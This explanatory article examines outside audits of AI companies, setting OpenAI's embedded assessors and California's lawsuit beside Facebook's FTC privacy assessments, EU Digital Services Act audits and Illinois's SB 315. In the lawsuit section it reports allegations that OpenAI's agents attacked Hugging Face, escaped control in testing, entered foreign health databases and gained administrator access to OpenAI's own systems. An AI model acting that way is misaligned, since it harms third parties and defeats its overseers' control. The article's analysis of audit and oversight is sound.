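Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict at Enron. A favourable report from Accenture will carry less weight than the same report from an assessor with nothing to sell to Anthropic, even if Accenture's assessment is strict.

Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, because the company will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find problems in their training runs, which may be useful but isn't an audit.

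Companies can also pressure assessors through deadlines. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five working days, reduced the scope of its work to fit, and got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says at least 20 working days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

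### Approved interviews and private messages

Critics of OpenAI's agreements mostly accept that the assessors are well qualified, but they object that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. It also objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors can investigate.

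The limits on interviews have drawn particular criticism. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays NPR reporting, says that assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve management before talking to anyone else. They also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that open conversations with staff help assessors find their blind spots.

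Choosing whom assessors interview is like choosing which files an auditor sees. OpenAI could keep a problem hidden without coaching anyone, by leaving the few people who know about it off the interview list. Old Slack messages would be a useful check because employees wrote them before they knew that assessors might ask. Everyday contact with staff also helps, as it helped the engineers who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom.

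Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This may protect OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say in whether Apollo can publish evidence against it.

Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI told NPR that there are no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

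The assessors' best answer to limits on their access is that they can tell the public what they couldn't check. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken its evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem. Suppose also that a company hiding one would refuse a certain request half the time, and a company with nothing to hide would refuse it 10% of the time to protect confidential information. If the assessor reports a refusal, the reader should raise her estimate to about 56%. If the assessor reports that the company agreed, she should lower it to 12%, even before learning what the assessor found. If the assessor can't mention refusals, the reader learns nothing from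 them.

The right loses its value if the company refuses half of all such requests whether or not it has anything to hide, because a refusal then leaves the reader's estimate at 20%. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or trade secrets, and those reasons could cover many requests. Anthropic's agreement with METR looks better in this respect because the two sides agreed on narrow categories for redaction in advance, so a redaction outside them would stand out.

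Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but says they don't meet Altman's commitment. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, also says that the programme contradicts the pledge, and that it treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. OpenAI had already fired him when he made this criticism.

### The dismissed researchers

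In the autumn, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside researcher. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named that researcher as Greenblatt. In September, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired them a week later.

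OpenAI says the people it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but a spokeswoman said this wasn't the only reason it fired them.

The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they were supposed to have mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Wang says she was told she had lost her job for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, also denies leaking anything.

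Outsiders can't tell who is right, since the evidence is in private messages and an internal investigation. Either way, the case may affect what assessors learn. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable if employees don't know which conversations are allowed. He wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, which has a legitimate interest in stopping real leaks.

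### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI the day it announced its four agreements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta argues that this made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. His office also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance.

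Several of the allegations fall outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues covered one attack, and their agreement excluded other targets and any wider pattern. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that agents allegedly got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

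The suit also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical parts of OpenAI's own systems. At a security conference in August, OpenAI had already disclosed a compromise of its infrastructure, but Wijk and colleagues could not investigate it. The trial by METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. That fits the complaint about poor oversight but doesn't show that the weaknesses contributed to the attack.

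No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and other companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them.

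Bonta's office has also had trouble getting information. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest. If OpenAI declines an embedded assessor's request, the assessor can only appeal to OpenAI's executives or board and report the refusal.

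## Legally required audits of technology companies

OpenAI and Anthropic admit outside assessors voluntarily, so they can limit what the assessors see and could end the arrangement. A company that is legally required to undergo audits cannot end them, and it may have less freedom to limit what the auditors see. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required outside assessments of Facebook's privacy controls since 2012. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. In all three cases the company hires its own auditor.

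### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy practices. The final order, of August 2012, required the company to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outsider assess it every two years. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) describes how much officials expected of these assessments. David Vladeck, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said auditors would ensure that Facebook and Google, which had a similar order, kept the promises in their privacy policies. A colleague predicted that an audit might take six months.

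Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme. The assessment started from nine claims that Facebook's management made about the programme, supported by 61 controls, according to a letter from Facebook (2015) to the FTC. PwC then tested the controls. In this kind of assessment, which accountants call an attestation, the company's management also chooses the criteria for passing. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* therefore distinguishes an assessment, which certifies that a company meets its own standard, from an audit against predefined criteria.

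Gray quotes a security expert who uses passwords to explain the difference between an assessment and an audit. An assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up access with a weak one. Only the auditor would discover if nobody had put the policy into effect.

Google's assessments covered seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The redacted 2012 report was 22 pages long, for a company that ran a search engine, an email service and YouTube. Gray worked from redacted reports like this one, so some of the detail she found missing may have been redacted.

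### A clean report during the Cambridge Analytica affair

PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2018) covers February 2015 to February 2017. PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy. But Facebook's executives had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misappropriated users' data. According to CBS News, it is unclear from the report whether Facebook told PwC.

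Unless Facebook told PwC about the problem, the assessment was unlikely to uncover it. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook generally gave outside app developers access to users' data without first screening them, requiring only that they agree to its policies. It also alleged that Facebook often based enforcement on whether it benefited financially from the developer. If a control only required developers to accept the policies, PwC could have checked a thousand acceptances and found no failures, even while some developers were breaking those policies.

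Gray also found no sign in the redacted reports that Facebook or Google had mapped where users' data went. Without such a map, an assessor can confirm that each control operates and still miss data leaving by a route that no control covers.

The scope was also narrow for companies that Facebook had bought. In 2015 the FTC asked for PwC to verify how its assessment had dealt with these acquisitions. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook passed it on to the FTC. PwC had left out affiliates that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. The FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017.

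PwC did find at least one relevant weakness. In 2013 it reported "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether makers of phones and other devices followed its data policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018). The public learned of this five years later from a letter Facebook sent to a senator, but the FTC probably knew much sooner because it received the early assessments.

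Google's experience was similar. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC gave Google a clean assessment in 2012, the year the FTC sued the company for bypassing privacy settings on Apple's Safari browser. The FTC had acted on a Wall Street Journal story, not on anything in an assessment. Vladeck told MLex that officials would probably write the orders differently given what they had since learned.

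PwC changed its verdict on Facebook in 2019. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes an unfinished assessment that PwC sent to Facebook that June. PwC wrote that, had it finished, it would have found Facebook's controls not effective enough. It criticised how Facebook authorised app developers, handled privacy incidents, trained staff and vetted new products.

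Facebook's controls might have deteriorated since 2017, but several of these faults seem old. PwC also had much more reason to look closely, because by then Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the FTC had reopened its case. The assessment shows that an auditor paid by the company can reach a harsh conclusion, but it came more than a year after the scandal.

### What the 2019 order changed

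In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new 20-year order. Assessments still take place every two years, but the assessor must now gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and can't rely mainly on what management says. The order forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor. When an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must send its records of the incident to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

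The assessor also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, and the FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The power to remove is probably more useful, since PwC had government approval too. The required privacy programme covers WhatsApp and Instagram.

These rules address most of the weaknesses in the earlier assessments. A requirement to report incidents, for example, would have made it harder for Facebook to leave the assessor unaware of something like Cambridge Analytica. But outsiders can't easily tell how well the new system works. The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) delivered the first assessment under the new order in June 2021. Swift (2021), in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, found signs that Facebook had changed its practices on facial recognition and in other areas, but the assessment was too heavily redacted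 for him to judge whether the company was fully complying.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including how they moderate content and disclose advertising. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them, according to the rule quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

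The platforms published the first round of reports at the end of 2024 and the second a year later. The table uses figures from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which takes the percentages from KPMG (2026). KPMG is also one of the auditors.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 21 |
| Services with a negative opinion | 18 | 19 |
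| Opinions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round of audits. In the second round, Stripchat got a fully positive report and Snapchat got a positive report with comments.

Auditors gave nearly every platform a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of their opinions on single obligations were negative. This can happen because each platform has many obligations. If auditors check 40 obligations per platform, and each has an independent 6% chance of failing, 92% of platforms will fail at least one. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how serious a platform's problems are.

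The hardest obligations to audit require platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews how all 19 first-round audit reports covered these obligations. The auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether the platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits.

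For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They didn't say whether the platforms should have assessed any feature they had already launched.

The auditors had some excuse. The law gave them no benchmark for a critical impact, so they would have had to invent one and defend it against their own client. Some standards are becoming clearer. In 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, published detailed guidelines on protecting children, covering areas such as default settings and age checks. Compact expects auditors to use them in the third round, for 2025–26. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the platforms didn't write.

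### When X replaced its auditor

The social network X received the most critical report on systemic risks. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not provide it. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the obligations concerning systemic risks.

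The Commission was already investigating X over the same obligations. An association of accounting firms had advised that auditors should often decline to give an opinion during such an investigation, because the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Auditors declined to judge AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on systemic risks because of such investigations, but FTI didn't follow the advice and judged X.

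X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round it hired BDO, which belongs to the association. BDO gave no opinion on any matter the Commission was investigating.

X may have changed auditors for some other reason. AliExpress also changed auditors, and some European audit rules require companies to rotate auditors to keep them independent. In Florida's restaurants, a new inspector usually found more problems, but the state chose the inspector, whereas X could choose an auditor whose policy on open investigations was already known. Other auditors will have noticed that X replaced FTI.

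The switch also affects the statistics. KPMG's percentages add up to 100 in both years, so they seem to exclude obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. Suppose 11 of 100 opinions are negative one year. If auditors decline to judge five of those 11 obligations the next year and nothing else changes, 6 of 95 opinions are negative. The negative share falls from 11% to 6%, as in the table, although no platform has improved. KPMG calls the results a "steady improvement". Some of the improvement may be real, but a count that covered the same platforms in both years and showed the missing opinions would be better evidence.

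In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its verification badges and for shortcomings in advertising transparency, but it had not yet decided on systemic risks. Albert argues that by waiting for the Commission to decide, auditors withdraw where outside scrutiny is most useful, and an investigation followed by appeals can take years. The Commission could solve this by telling auditors to give their opinion anyway and state what evidence they lacked.

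### Illinois and the AI developers

Illinois's SB 315 is binding, unlike the voluntary White House accord that OpenAI cited when it announced its embedded assessments. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires large developers of leading AI models to publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from models the company uses internally. Each developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

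Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits. Those laws rely mainly on what developers publish and report to the state.

The table compares the Illinois audits with the older ones. The Illinois entries also draw on McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* and a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A dash marks a term that the sources don't specify.

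| | Facebook, 2012 order | Facebook, 2019 order | EU Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Replaced | In force | Two rounds by the end of 2025 | Enacted in 2026; audits from 2028 |
| Frequency | Every two years | Every two years | At least yearly | Yearly |
| Notice | Regular cycle | Regular cycle | Regular cycle | Regular cycle |
| Scope | Facebook's privacy controls, without independent affiliates | Privacy programme, including WhatsApp and Instagram | The platform's duties under the Act | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks; internal controls |
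| Who hires the auditor | Facebook | Facebook; the FTC can approve or remove | The platform | The developer; pay can't depend on the result |
| Access | Documents on the controls | Independent sampling and testing; incident records within 30 days | — | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published ones |
| Publication | Redacted report | Redacted report | Audit report and the platform's response | "High-level summary" within 30 days |
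| Penalty for violations | $5 billion in 2019 | Includes criminal penalties for false certification | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Civil penalties |

Illinois gives the auditor a stronger legal position than an embedded assessor has. A developer breaks the law if it withholds material the auditor needs, although the two may disagree about what is "reasonably necessary". The auditor can also compare the published framework with the unredacted version, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the developer must keep for five years.

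Employees are a second source of information. Developers have to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employees who use it, and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. If auditors can read those summaries, they may learn about problems that nobody would have put in a safety document.

Lawyers describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the Act, says the compliance audit covers only the section on safety frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster read the Act similarly. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported every serious safety incident to the state.

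The narrower reading also has the same main weakness as Facebook's early assessments. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework. One developer might promise to "consider" outside test results before a release, while another promises not to release a model until outsiders have confirmed that its safeguards work. The second developer could fail its audit while the first easily passes, even if the second is more careful. An auditor can reduce this problem by describing how demanding the promises are, as well as whether the company kept them.

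### Four levels of assurance

A law can require an audit without specifying how deep it must go. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels as a standard way to describe that depth. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in policies | Practice that differs from the documents; anything hidden |
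| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews across teams | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything in the company | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
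| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor can draw broader conclusions at each level. At level 1, she might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she could report that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At level 3, she could report that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A level 4 conclusion should hold even if the company was trying hard to cheat, so Brundage and colleagues suggest level 4 for agreements between countries such as the United States and China.

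The levels also differ in how independent auditors have to be. Level 1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. At level 3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

Much of the framework is meant to keep a correct finding from misleading people about the company. An auditor might examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model, much as PwC left out Facebook's independent affiliates, or might test a model just before the company gives it new tools. Two components might be safe separately but dangerous together. The public product might be secure while the computers that store the model are easy to break into.

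Illinois's audits could reach level 2, because the auditor can demand the material she needs. But an auditor who mainly reads the framework and asks managers whether they followed it would be closer to level 1, even with unredacted documents. The audits can't reach level 3 as long as the developer pays for them. California's and New York's laws aren't on the scale because they require no audit.

The levels are for AI companies, so Facebook's assessments don't fit them exactly either. Those under the 2012 order relied heavily on management's claims, which is something like level 1. The independent sampling and testing under the 2019 order resemble level 2. Assessments under both orders covered two full years, so a long period doesn't by itself make an audit deep.

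A yearly audit can also be out of date for most of the year. If a developer makes an important change to its model or safeguards every two months, the results describe the current system for two months at most. Brundage and colleagues recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, which is therefore the best fit for Illinois's yearly cycle. They also recommend extra reviews after major releases or incidents, automated monitoring of the model's daily behaviour, and letting findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

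### Objections to mandatory audits

One practical objection is that too few people can do the work. The $1 million for a level 2 audit would pay one senior engineer for between four months and two years at the salaries leading AI companies offer. If the law required audits, large accounting firms might therefore do most of them, as they did under the Digital Services Act.

Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of these models, and it has given prospective auditors about a year and a half to prepare. Guaranteed demand for audits also gives people a reason to train as auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for subjects such as biology or security, and that a new body could accredit auditors. These measures should help, but if only two or three audit firms qualify by 2028, each will be hard to replace or discipline.

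Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have developed such standards over decades, but standards for assessing AI companies are only beginning to appear. An auditor could therefore interpret the phrase strictly or use it to justify merely completing a checklist.

Waiting for better standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn what to check partly by doing audits. The EU's guidelines on children, for example, came after the first round of audits. But early practice can also set a low standard, as the accountants' advice on open investigations did. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. It could correct poor practices before they become normal, if it existed when the first audits began.

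The most serious objection is that a weak audit can be worse than none. Gray argues that people may share more personal information because they think the FTC is protecting it. The size of that effect is unknown, but a clean report means little if the auditor passes almost every company, good or bad, and many readers won't know how rarely companies fail.

A clean report might also protect the company from the regulator. Gray cites a dissent by Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, who argued that the agency shouldn't fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Under that principle, PwC's 2017 report could have helped Facebook's defence. Gray proposes that the FTC state that passing an assessment is no defence. Lawmakers could set the same rule for AI audits, and could let the state pay another auditor to repeat part of the work at a few companies each year.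 The repeat audits would show whether the first auditors were passing companies that should have failed.

Companies also worry that auditors will leak their secrets. The risk is small at level 1, where the auditor mostly sends queries. It is real at deeper levels, but companies can reduce it by making auditors work on site and dividing sensitive material among them. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. An auditor who examines how a company stores its models might prevent a larger theft than the audit makes possible.

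Protecting secrets also limits what the public learns. Illinois requires only a high-level summary, so a reader may not be able to tell a level 2 audit from a few weeks of reading documents. The summary could solve much of this problem without exposing anything sensitive if it stated how long the auditor spent, which systems she tested herself, and which conclusions rely on what the company told her.
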